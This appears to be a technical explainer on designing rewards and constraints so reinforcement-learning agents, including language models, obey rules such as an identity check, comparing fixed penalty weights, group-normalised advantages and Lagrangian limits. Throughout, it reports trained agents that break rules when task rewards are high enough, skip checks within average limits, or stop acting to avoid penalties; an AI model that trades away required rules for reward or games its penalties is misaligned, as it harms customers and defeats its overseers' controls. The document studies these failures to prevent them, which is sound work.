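In the worked example, task and conduct stakes each range from 0.25 to 3, and humans never reward the task when the conduct stakes are 2 or more. The weights that lose the least growth are θ_T = 2.18 and θ_C = 2.98. When the conduct stakes are 2.5, a policy with these weights breaks the rule more than half the time if the task stakes exceed 3.4. Putting other task stakes into the formula gives a violation probability of about 0.5% at 1, 29% at 3 and 99.6% at 6.

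With a fixed penalty weight, a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation. This follows from the weighted sum itself and does not depend on the evolutionary model. The claim about forgone gains is less general, because real developers don't usually delete every copy that chose the unrewarded action, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy changes if those copies partly survive.

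They also note that other single-number rewards may not have this weakness. The multiplicative discount described earlier seems to be an example. If skipping the check multiplies the task reward by m, the agent compares 0.9mV for skipping with 0.7V for checking. V cancels out, so when m is below about 0.78 the agent performs the check however valuable the ticket is.

Brennan and colleagues propose a policy that learns from experience in each situation. If a situation has occurred n times, and humans rewarded the task in k of them, the agent takes the task action with probability

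f = (α + k)/(α + β + n)

where α and β are starting values that represent its inclination before any experience. The stakes don't appear in this formula, so raising them has no effect. In the worked example, the learned policy needed about 1,260 generations, or nine encounters with each situation, before it did better than the best fixed weights.

A different weakness of the learned policy is that later training can undo it. Suppose humans have rewarded the conduct action in 100 encounters with a situation, and developers then train the agent against an automated scorer that rewards only task completion. With α = β = 1, half of the copies will be breaking the rule after another 100 encounters. An evaluator who checks one decision per encounter is more likely than not to see a violation within 12 encounters. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibiting an action outright when designers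 are certain that humans never want it.

They also trained small neural networks, some of them by reinforcement learning. Within the range of task stakes used in training, these networks always obeyed a rule that humans never wanted broken. At stakes of 6, twice the training maximum, they broke it with probability 0.83, or 0.69 if training had repeatedly replayed past experience. Higher stakes led them to break the rule even though they had no explicit weight for task stakes. The figures are averages over five training runs in an artificial environment, so they aren't estimates for language models. A developer can run the same test on a language agent by keeping the rule fixed and raising the value of the task.

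### A sweep of nine weights

In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, varying one penalty weight while holding the others constant. Their penalty is for physical effort rather than for breaking a rule, but it enters the reward in the same way.

In the main task, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. The reward was

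R = 8·(correct press) − (distance from the button) − w·(effort)

with a transformed measure of distance. The researchers tried nine values of w: 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. They repeated the sweep for four definitions of effort. One penalised only the squared muscle commands, and the others added or substituted terms such as joint acceleration, changes in torque, or jerky movement.

Success tended to fall once w reached about 2, though the exact point depended on the definition. Above 10, agents trained with three of the four definitions either failed the task or pressed only the button nearest their starting position. Agents trained with squared muscle commands alone were the least sensitive to w. Very small weights didn't necessarily make the arm faster. Below 0.2, some agents settled into awkward movements, and one occasionally struggled to press the red button correctly.

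When the effort penalty was too heavy, some arms didn't move at all, and others rose without bending at the elbow. Staying still avoids most of the effort. A heavy compliance penalty can also make doing nothing the best choice, as in the earlier calculation for Microsoft's Toolkit. If the agent can complete the task without breaking the rule, a high weight should do less damage, provided the agent discovers how.

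Selder and colleagues conclude that designers can usually choose from a fairly wide range of weights. This is compatible with threshold behaviour, since changing a weight matters only when it makes a different behaviour more rewarding. But a designer doesn't know in advance where the range ends, and in this sweep the end moved when the researchers changed how they measured effort.

### Why a weight does not carry over

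The effect of a penalty weight depends on the scales of the task reward and the violation cost. If a developer multiplies all task rewards by 10, skipping the identity check gains 2 instead of 0.2. A λ of 0.5 was enough to enforce the check before, but is now too low. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) includes a technique to make tuning independent of the relative numerical scales of reward and cost. Group-relative training of language models also rescales rewards, which changes the effective weight in ways that need separate treatment.

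Researchers may need to choose the weight separately for each environment, even among standard test environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sweep of eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. For each environment, the researchers looked for the largest weight up to which the average return stayed above 75% of the return without a penalty. No weight qualified in the CarGoal environment, because even the smallest weight, 0.3, reduced the agent's return by at least a quarter.

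Episode length affects the trade-off when one part of the reward arrives at every step and another arrives only once. Suppose the company subtracts 0.05 from the ticket agent's reward for each step it spends working on an unverified account. A shortcut that takes five steps incurs a penalty of 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 it gains. If the agent learns to finish in three steps, the penalty falls to 0.15 and the violation becomes worthwhile, even though λ is the same.

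Selder and colleagues found a related effect with bonuses. Without an effort penalty, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate in the button task, where the agent received one bonus per correct press. In another task, the arm had to follow a moving target and could earn the bonus at every step. A weight of 8 led to worse tracking than smaller weights in that task, probably because the repeated bonuses outweighed the other terms. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, accounts for episode length by dividing an episode's cost limit by its number of steps before updating penalties.

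The required weight also depends on how often a shortcut results in a violation. Suppose only a fraction q of accounts legally require an identity check and the agent can't tell which ones. Skipping the check still gains 0.2 per ticket, but the average penalty is qλ, so λ must exceed 0.2/q. The threshold is 0.4 if half the accounts require a check and 2 if one in ten does. If a company's mix of customers changes, it may therefore need a new weight to enforce the same rule.

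Changes in the agent's abilities have a similar effect. If the agent gets better at helping customers find their codes and closes 85% of tickets with the check, skipping it gains only 0.05 and a λ of 0.1 is enough. If the agent finds a shortcut that earns more reward, a weight that worked early in training may stop working later. The average reward may not reveal the problem. At λ = 0.5, an agent that skips 1% of checks loses 0.005 per ticket on average to the penalty, and if its violations double, the loss is still only 0.01.

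Developers usually have to find the weight by trial and error, and each trial can require a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a neural network that could keep at most half of its parameters. They began with one penalty weight that left 25% of the parameters and another that left 85%, then repeatedly tried values in between. They needed seven training runs in total to get close to 50%. With several rules, the search is harder because the developer has to choose the weights jointly.

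They accept fixed penalties for soft preferences but object to them for requirements that a developer must not trade away, partly because fixed penalties make developers harder to hold accountable. A developer who lowers λ relaxes the rule, but the change can pass for routine tuning. An auditor can check a limit such as "no more than 1% of tickets closed without a check" against the company's records, but can't check a λ of 0.5 in the same way, because the violation rate it produces depends on the reward scale, the tickets and the agent.

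## How language-model training changes the effective weight

The calculations so far assumed that a violation always lowers the agent's reward by λ. Developers often train language models with methods that first rescale the rewards by an amount that depends on how the model's other attempts at the same prompt scored. On one prompt, a penalty of 0.01 can then have the same effect as a penalty of 1, while on another it can have almost no effect.

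### Scoring attempts against each other

The best-known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the training program gives each attempt a reward. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. This gives the advantage of attempt i:

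A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

The program then updates the model to make the tokens (words or parts of words) in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits the effect of any one update. Because the other attempts serve as the baseline, developers don't need to train a second network to predict the reward. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

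Suppose the ticket agent makes four attempts at a ticket and closes it each time, but skips the identity check once. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ. The mean is 1 − λ/4, so the attempt with the violation is 3λ/4 below it. The standard deviation is √3·λ/4, or about 0.43λ. Dividing −3λ/4 by this gives −√3, or about −1.73, and λ cancels out. A penalty of 0.01 and a penalty of 1 therefore discourage the violation equally. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently and get −1.5, but λ cancels there too.)

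Now suppose two attempts close the ticket and two fail, and one of the successful attempts skips the check. With λ = 0.01, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.4975 and the standard deviation is about the same, which gives advantages of 1.01 for the clean success, 0.99 for the success with a violation and −1.00 for each failure. Training therefore reinforces the success with a violation almost as strongly as the clean one.

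The gap in advantage between a clean success and a success with a violation is λ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. With λ = 0.01, the gap is 2.31 when all four attempts succeed, about 115 times the gap of 0.02 when two fail.

The effective weight therefore depends on the success rate. If the agent succeeds half the time, all four attempts have the same outcome in one group in eight. At a success rate of 5% or 95%, this happens in about 81% of groups. A small penalty can thus dominate early in training, when nearly every attempt fails, lose most of its influence as the agent improves, and dominate again once the agent succeeds at nearly every attempt.

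This can reverse what the agent learns. In the ticket example, λ had to exceed 0.2 to make checking worthwhile. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the agent currently skips half its checks. In groups of four where some attempts succeed and others fail, training favours skipping on average. But in 41% of groups all four attempts have the same outcome, so the penalty alone determines the advantages, which favours checking. Overall, the push towards checking is about twice as strong as the push towards skipping, so training would teach the agent to check even though skipping earns a higher expected return.

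Severity tiers can also lose their effect. Under the default settings of Microsoft's Toolkit, a critical violation lowers the reward far more than a low-severity one. But if three of the four attempts in a group succeed without violations, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 whether its violation was low or critical. The tiers affect the advantage only when the group's rewards also differ in some other way.

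### Dropping the division or normalising each term

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Another is to calculate separate advantages for the task reward and the violation cost, and only then combine them:

A = A_task − λ·A_violation

The table gives the advantages for the two groups above under each method.

| Method | λ | All succeed: violation | Two succeed: clean success | Two succeed: success with violation |
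|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add rewards, then normalise | 0.01 | −1.73 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Add rewards, then normalise | 1 | −1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Add rewards, subtract mean only | 0.01 | −0.0075 | 0.5025 | 0.4925 |
| Add rewards, subtract mean only | 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Normalise separately, then add | 0.01 | −0.017 | 1.006 | 0.983 |
| Normalise separately, then add | 1 | −1.73 | 1.58 | −0.73 |

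Subtracting only the mean restores the original trade-off. The gap between a clean success and a success with a violation is λ in both groups, and the ticket agent again has a reason to check only if λ exceeds 0.2. But the scale of each reward also matters again, so a term with a wide range can outweigh the others.

Separate normalisation makes the gap 2.31λ in both groups, so the weight has an effect even when every attempt succeeds. But it doesn't restore the original trade-off exactly, because it also gives violations more effective weight as they become rarer. In very large groups, the ticket agent would need a λ of about 0.25 to favour checking if it currently skips half of its checks, but only about 0.10 if it skips one in twenty. Under separate normalisation, severity also has no effect when only one attempt in the group contains a violation.

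*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately as a general replacement for GRPO when there are several rewards. Its simplest example has two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one attempt passes neither test, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other passes one or both. Normalising each reward first makes the advantage for passing both twice as large as for passing one.

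GDPO also normalises the combined advantages across the batch of prompts, which prevents them from growing as developers add rewards. This could bring back part of the original problem. If nearly every prompt in a batch produces attempts with identical outcomes, most of the variation comes from the advantages for a small penalty, and normalising across the batch enlarges them.

The researchers compared the three methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for following the required output format was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, GRPO produced correctly formatted answers 76.3% of the time and GDPO 80.7%. The third method, which omits the division, produced them 0% of the time, although its average accuracy (29.3%) was close to GRPO's (30.2%).

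Liu and colleagues suggest that dropping the division made training unstable. The difference in scale may also have contributed, since correctness could change the reward six times as much as format could. A developer who drops the division would at least need to put the rewards on comparable scales first. Other researchers have begun to use GDPO. When several rewards apply, for example, *APE* (2026) uses it instead of GRPO to train a system that rewrites prompts for image generators.

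### A sweep of lava penalties

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a general formula for the effective weight. When a program adds the rewards before normalising, it in effect multiplies the normalised cost by

λ · (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the combined reward)

For λ = 0.01, the effective weight is 1 in the group where all four attempts succeed and about 0.009 in the group where two fail. Changing one penalty also changes the denominator, which changes the effective weights of the task reward and every other penalty.

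The consequences were tested in a simulated world of 10 by 10 tiles. The agent starts on a random tile and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a random goal within 80 steps. A fifth of the tiles are lava, and stepping on one brings a penalty of 1 before weighting. The agent's battery loses 5% of its charge at every step, and a second penalty applies whenever the charge falls below 10%. The agent can recharge by 20% per step if it stays still. It can see lava only within two tiles.

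The researchers tried nine fixed lava weights from 0 to 1, each with a battery weight of 0 or 0.1, and trained the agent in groups of eight attempts. When they added the rewards before normalising, even the smallest positive lava weight, 0.01, reduced lava visits almost to the minimum, so larger weights could have little further effect. Early in training, most groups probably contained no successful attempt, so the lava penalty would have determined the advantages however small it was.

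When the researchers normalised each term first, lava visits fell more gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. The two penalties also traded off against each other. With the battery penalty on, the agent visited lava more often at lava weights up to 0.5. Under summed rewards, the battery penalty didn't affect lava visits.

A designer who wants the agent never to touch lava might prefer the result under summed rewards. But summed rewards can also enforce a rule too weakly. Girgis and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes, with a reward that combined progress and comfort with three rules: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. Before this training, the model stayed on the drivable area in 78.9% of scenes based on real driving. After training with summed rewards, compliance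 fell to 64.3%, even though that rule had 80% of the total weight, while the score for progress along the route rose from 0.836 to 0.967.

This may be partly because some groups have identical compliance outcomes. When all attempts in a group stay on the drivable area, or all leave it, the rule doesn't affect the advantages, and the program enlarges small differences in progress. Normalising separately with the same weights gave 76.5% compliance, which is much better than 64.3% but still slightly worse than before training, so separate normalisation didn't make the fixed weights a good choice.

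In the same comparison, separate normalisation did better than summed rewards on school mathematics problems, where the researchers adjusted the weights during training with Lagrange multipliers (explained in the next section). A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly with separate normalisation and 73.1% with summed rewards.

### Weights that fail to steer the model

Changing a reward's weight may have little effect, even when each reward is normalised separately. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. The length limit is similar to a compliance rule, since breaking it often helps the model succeed. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

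Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers to competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points under either GRPO or GDPO. The model exceeded the limit clearly more often only at a weight of 0.25. The researchers' explanation is that writing a shorter answer is much easier than finding a correct one. In a run with a smaller model and equal weights, the model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 updates, while its correctness fell.

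Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the length weight steadily increased over-long answers. The equivalent for a compliance rule would be a compliance bonus that the agent earns only if it also succeeds at the task. Like the multiplicative discount, this would give an agent that expects to fail no reason to comply.

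Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether giving one objective more weight improves the score on that objective. They trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (following the rules of the notation), readability, and meaning (similarity to a reference diagram). Invalid output earned −1. They used a variant of GRPO with groups of four attempts, and compared equal weights with 3:1:1 weights favouring each score in turn. The results below are for models they had first fine-tuned on example diagrams.

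| Score that received extra weight | Llama 3.1 8B: equal weights | Llama 3.1 8B: 3:1:1 | Qwen 2.5 14B: equal weights | Qwen 2.5 14B: 3:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Meaning | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

For Llama, every score fell when it received extra weight. For Qwen, only readability improved, and the syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.812 in the same run. Rombach and colleagues suggest that a model's four attempts may barely differ on the favoured score, in which case the advantages would be mostly noise, which extra weight would amplify.

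The paper recommends equal weights as the default, but its results support this less strongly than the table suggests. It reports two runs of the equal-weight reward, using two mathematically equivalent programs. The syntax scores were 0.869 and 0.926 for the fine-tuned Llama, and 0.839 and 0.664 for a Llama model without the fine-tuning. An unlucky run with equal weights can therefore score about as low as the 0.662 in the table. Repeated runs of each configuration would be needed to tell how much of the fall in score came from the weights.

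In their comparison of penalties for invalid output, one term again changes the influence of the rest. Suppose two valid diagrams score 0.9 and 0.7, and two other attempts are invalid. If invalid output scores 0, the valid diagrams have advantages of 1.23 and 0.74. If it scores −1, their advantages are 1.11 and 0.89. The invalid attempts have an advantage of about −1 either way, but the stronger penalty more than halves the gap between the better and the worse diagram.

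In the experiment, changing this penalty from −1 to 0 had no significant effect on Llama, but Qwen's syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and its readability score rose from 0.923 to 0.964. Qwen had started to produce nearly the same simple structure for every description. Rombach and colleagues think the penalty had kept its output varied, because different processes need different valid diagrams. They attribute the lack of effect on Llama to the fact that it already produced valid output reliably. After fine-tuning alone, however, Llama produced valid output for only 36 of 105 descriptions, compared with 78 for Qwen.

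### Penalising actions and rewarding outcomes

Groups with identical outcomes can also be useful, since a penalty gives the model something to learn from them. This is the starting point of RLVP, the method that Li and Shi developed for rules an outcome reward can't teach. They write the reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ measures behaviour along the way and β is its weight. The variance of the reward within a group is then

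Var(R) = Var(O) + β²·Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ)

The covariance, Cov(O, Φ), measures whether attempts with better outcomes also tend to have better behaviour. If all attempts succeed or all fail, Var(O) and the covariance are zero, and only β²·Var(Φ) remains. The model can then learn from the group only if its attempts differ in Φ. Penalties often differ between attempts, because some attempts break a rule and others don't. Rewards for partial progress may not differ. For example, when Li and Shi tried to reward a 30-billion-parameter model for the share of software tests it passed, it passed none in 156 attempts.

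Their method puts the outcome reward in one channel and the rule engine's penalties in another, along with a credit for each action that fulfils a requirement, such as completing an identity check. It normalises the channels separately before combining them, and applies each penalty only to the tokens of the offending action. In the ticket example, by contrast, an advantage of −1.73 discourages everything the agent wrote during the attempt, including the useful parts.

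On the simulated tasks described earlier, the full method brought the share of episodes without violations close to 100% and kept task success high. Li and Shi also tested it on TerminalBench, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a real shell. The rule engine penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, violations averaged 0.66 per episode with the penalty and 3.71 with the outcome reward alone. With the penalty, the model also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of about 4, so it hadn't avoided violations by doing nothing.

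Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. But because both rates are so low, the experiment can't show whether avoiding destructive commands would reduce the success rate of a model that usually completes its tasks, a limitation Li and Shi acknowledge.

A 30-billion-parameter model was trained to prove theorems with no outcome reward and a penalty only for proof steps that produced errors. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to stop attempting proofs. Adding a credit for progress rescued one run of three.

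Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check. A penalty for unproductive steps, for instance, encourages the agent to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and use the penalty to influence how the agent acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent learns what to do instead.
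4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the compliant action during training, and that it can't easily fake it.

The fourth rule matters because training can reinforce only what the model does. In one test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it didn't, the computer reported success but changed nothing. The agent never discovered the requirement, and every method that relied on rewards alone failed. It learned the procedure from a single scripted demonstration. The full method therefore includes a few such demonstrations. It also phases out the penalties and credits once compliance levels off.

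Li and Shi also warn against using a language model to judge compliance. They compared a fixed rule with a judge that caught every violation but was wrong in about 6% of the cases it flagged. Violations averaged 0.38 per episode with the rule and 0.94 with the judge, and the judge-trained agents never completed the task. Agents trained with the rule had an average task success of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is consistent with one complete success and two complete failures, although Li and Shi call the rule decisive in every run.

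Even exact rules can make an agent passive if they have little to do with the task. In simulated airline customer service, generic rules such as confirming before making a change led the model to stop making any changes within a few training updates. Rules based on the airline's policy avoided this, but never beat the outcome reward alone on average, because they couldn't specify which permitted change the customer wanted, and working that out was the difficult part.

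There are further reasons to wait for independent replication. Pine AI, the phone-agent company that employs Li, has a commercial interest in the result. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent, Claude Code, did the planning, coding, experiments and writing, while the two researchers directed and reviewed the work by voice. The paper also contains inconsistencies. For example, the figure with the main results on simulated tasks lists three training runs in its title and five in its caption.

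## Limits on violations instead of fixed penalty weights

A company may accept skipped identity checks on 10% of tickets, but a fixed penalty weight λ can't produce that rate, because raising λ switches the agent from skipping every check to skipping none. The company can instead set a 10% limit and let training adjust λ until the agent meets it.

### The constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs to the ordinary decision problem and sets a limit on each. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. With one cost, the task is to find the policy π that

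maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost of an episode (discounted or not) and d is the limit.

In the ticket example, let s be the share of tickets on which the agent skips the check. The expected task reward is 0.7 + 0.2s, and the expected cost is s, which is limited to 0.1. Every extra skip raises the reward, so the best permitted policy skips exactly 10% of checks and earns 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72.

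If all tickets look alike to the agent, it can follow this policy only by choosing at random. Altman proved that a finite constrained problem has a best policy that stays the same over time but may need to randomise. Kushwaha and colleagues mention this for problems with several limits, but here a single limit is enough to require randomising.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is

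L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, λd is constant, so maximising L is the same as maximising the return under the familiar reward r − λc. Here λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

For the tickets, L = 0.7 + 0.2s − λ(s − 0.1). If λ is below 0.2, the agent maximises L by skipping every check, which gives 0.9 − 0.9λ. If λ is above 0.2, it skips none, which gives 0.7 + 0.1λ. This maximum is never lower than the reward of the best permitted policy, because the last term of L is zero or positive for any policy within the limit. The solver therefore finds the λ that minimises the maximum. This is λ = 0.2, where both expressions equal 0.72, the reward of the best permitted policy.

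The two values match in finite problems because a policy can be described by how often the agent takes each action in each state, and return and cost are both linear in those frequencies. A linear program can therefore find the best policy when the problem is small and its probabilities are known.

No fixed λ makes the policy the company wants, skipping 10% of checks, the only optimal one. Even at the right value, λ = 0.2, L equals 0.72 for every value of s, so skipping 10% of checks scores the same as skipping all of them or none.

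### One round of training

When λ rises slightly, the maximum of L changes at the rate d − J_c. To lower the maximum, the training program raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and reduces it otherwise:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η is a step size. A round of training then has four steps:

1. The agent works through a batch of tickets, and the program records the rewards and costs.
2. The program estimates one set of advantages for the reward and another for the cost.
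3. Keeping λ fixed, it updates the policy towards actions with a high reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage.
4. It compares the average cost with the limit and updates λ.

Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the agent immediately adopts the best policy for the current λ and performs the check if there is a tie. In the first round it skips every check. The cost is 0.9 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.09, and two more such rounds bring it to 0.27. The agent now performs every check, which puts the cost 0.1 below the limit, and λ falls by 0.01 per round. When λ reaches 0.19, the agent skips every check again and λ rises to 0.28.

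From then on, the pattern repeats every ten rounds, with nine rounds of perfect compliance and one round without any checks. Skipped checks average exactly 10% over a cycle, but a developer who stops training gets an agent that either always checks or never does, depending on the round. To get the intended 10%, she could save the policies from a whole cycle and pick one at random for each ticket.

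### Oscillation and overshoot

Real agents change gradually, which softens these jumps but doesn't prevent the cycle. Suppose the agent skips half the checks and that share is falling. λ keeps rising while the share is above 10%, so it peaks just as the agent meets the limit. The penalty is then too strong, and the agent is more cautious than necessary until λ has come back down. Then the share rises above 10% again.

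Stooke and colleagues treat this as a control engineering problem. The standard update is integral control, since λ reflects the sum of all past excesses. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing, giving proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. With a proportional factor of 0.5, an agent that skips 30% of checks immediately faces an extra penalty of 0.1, which disappears as the share approaches 10%.

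Damping can determine whether the multiplier update converges to the right solution. In the cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues, no fixed penalty coefficient led to the best permitted choice. The standard multiplier update doesn't converge to it either, because at any given λ the penalised loss pushes the solution towards one end of the range. With a large enough proportional term, the multiplier responds fast enough to push the solution back, and the method found the right answer at every limit they tested.

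The evidence for PID in reinforcement learning is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety constraints. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method described below, found no significant difference between PID and the plain Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, address the same delay with a different correction. Whenever the agent exceeds the limit, their method uses the weight

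λ + α · (J_c − d) / ‖∇J_c‖²

where ‖∇J_c‖ measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy, and α is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove in one update. If the cost barely responds, the correction is larger. If it responds strongly, the correction is smaller, to avoid overshooting. Within the limit the extra term is zero, so it doesn't change which policy solves the problem.

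They compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five training runs each and a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. The table shows the return for three of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | CSPO | Plain Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
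| CarGoal (navigation) | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |

CSPO had the best return among methods within the limit on all four navigation tasks, but some of these wins are narrow. On CarGoal, the plain Lagrangian had a slightly higher return and was excluded only because its cost was 1.8 above the limit. On HalfCheetah, PID and another established method, FOCOPS, had returns about 40% higher than CSPO's while staying within the limit. PID's results range from excellent to very poor, so a developer can't assume that a remedy for oscillation will work on a new task.

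### Penalising only the excess

A fixed number can enforce the limit if the penalty applies only to the excess over it. The ticket agent's objective becomes

0.7 + 0.2s − κ · max(0, s − 0.1)

For any κ above 0.2, the best choice is s = 0.1, the policy that no fixed λ could make the unique best choice. The program has to calculate this penalty from the average over many tickets, because one skipped check doesn't show whether the agent's skip rate is above 10%. Ramirez and colleagues criticize fixed penalties but exempt classical penalty methods of this kind.

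κ must be at least as large as the multiplier that solves the constrained problem, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Choosing a very large κ to be safe amplifies errors in the estimated gradients, as Belouadah and colleagues point out. Suppose κ is 100 and the agent's true rate of skipping checks is 10%, which meets its limit. In a batch of 100 tickets, it might easily skip 13 checks by chance. The penalty would then be 3, about four times the expected task reward.

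These penalties also start only after the agent crosses the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this causes abrupt changes in learning and unstable training near the boundary. Their method adds a small reward for staying below the limit, and this reward levels off as the cost falls further. If x is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is proportional to x when x is positive and to α(e^(x/α) − 1) when x is negative.

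The smoother penalty can make the agent too cautious. With α = 1 and a penalty factor of 1, the ticket agent's best policy would be to skip no checks, earning 0.70 instead of 0.72. This seems to contradict the paper's theorem that the solution stays the same whenever the factor is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. The paper does give a separate bound on the method's error, and a smaller α would bring the agent closer to the limit.

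### Limits that hold only on average

The constraint J_c ≤ d applies to an expected value, so an agent could meet the 10% limit by skipping every check on one day in ten. An impostor could empty a customer's account on that day, even though the agent stayed within the limit on average.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured this gap on CarGoal. They trained an agent to keep its average cost below 25, and it met the limit with an average of 24.4. But its cost exceeded 25 in 36.4% of episodes, and the average cost in those episodes was 46.0.

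An average limit can also rule out sensible compromises, such as asking every customer the short question from the earlier example. With an average limit of 0.4, the agent does better by randomly mixing skipped checks and full checks. To make the agent ask the short question, the company would have to apply the limit to each ticket.

The agent also uses its permitted violations where skipping gains the most, for example on customers who have lost access to their email. A company that worries about this group needs a separate limit for it, with its own multiplier.

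### Budgets carried in the agent's state

To keep each episode within a limit d, the agent needs its remaining allowance as an input. Designers can add this number to the state, start it at d and subtract each cost as it occurs. The agent can then behave differently with five skips left than with none.

*Saute RL* combines such a budget with a penalty for exceeding it. On a driving task, its agent had an average cost of 0.22 during training, and at least 99% of episodes had no cost. The PID Lagrangian agent had an average cost of 13.72, with a cost of 48 or more in the worst tenth of episodes. The two agents had similar scores on the task itself, at 2.81 and 2.91 respectively. But if at most 1% of the *Saute RL* agent's episodes produced its entire average cost, those episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22.

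The penalty creates a sudden drop in reward when the agent exceeds the limit. Suppose the ticket agent may skip 10 checks in a shift of 100 tickets and receives a penalty of 50 for going over. The tenth skip gains 0.2 and the eleventh loses 49.8, though the two situations are almost identical. A neural network that predicts future reward tends to smooth over this drop, which could make the agent too careful with one skip left and too careless with none. The agent also can't learn about the penalty until it has exceeded the limit at least once. If the design then gives a fixed negative reward for every remaining ticket, more violations in that shift add no further penalty.

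Researchers have tried several ways to soften the drop. According to Moghimi and Ávila Pires, Saute RL increases the penalty gradually during training, and a successor, Simmer, gradually changes the budget instead. Their method, UCP, limits the expected excess over the budget and adjusts a multiplier to enforce that limit. An episode that exceeds a budget of 25 by 1 then counts much less than one that exceeds it by 35.

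They also train UCP with a different random budget in each episode, so that an operator can choose the budget after training. The table gives their results on CarGoal with a budget of 25.

| What the agent had to limit | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, no budget in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, random budgets in the state | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
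| Excess over budget, random budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess over budget, trained only for 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Compared with the ordinary Lagrangian agent in the top row, UCP earns about 9% less return and goes over budget in about a third as many episodes. Training for a single budget almost eliminates these episodes, but it lowers the return by another 10% and the operator can no longer adjust the budget.

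Earlier methods used a discounted budget, dividing the running total by γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, a cost from the first step counts 2.7 times as much after 100 steps. Agents with this budget did much worse than agents that added up their costs without discounting, which is also how the benchmark measures the limit.

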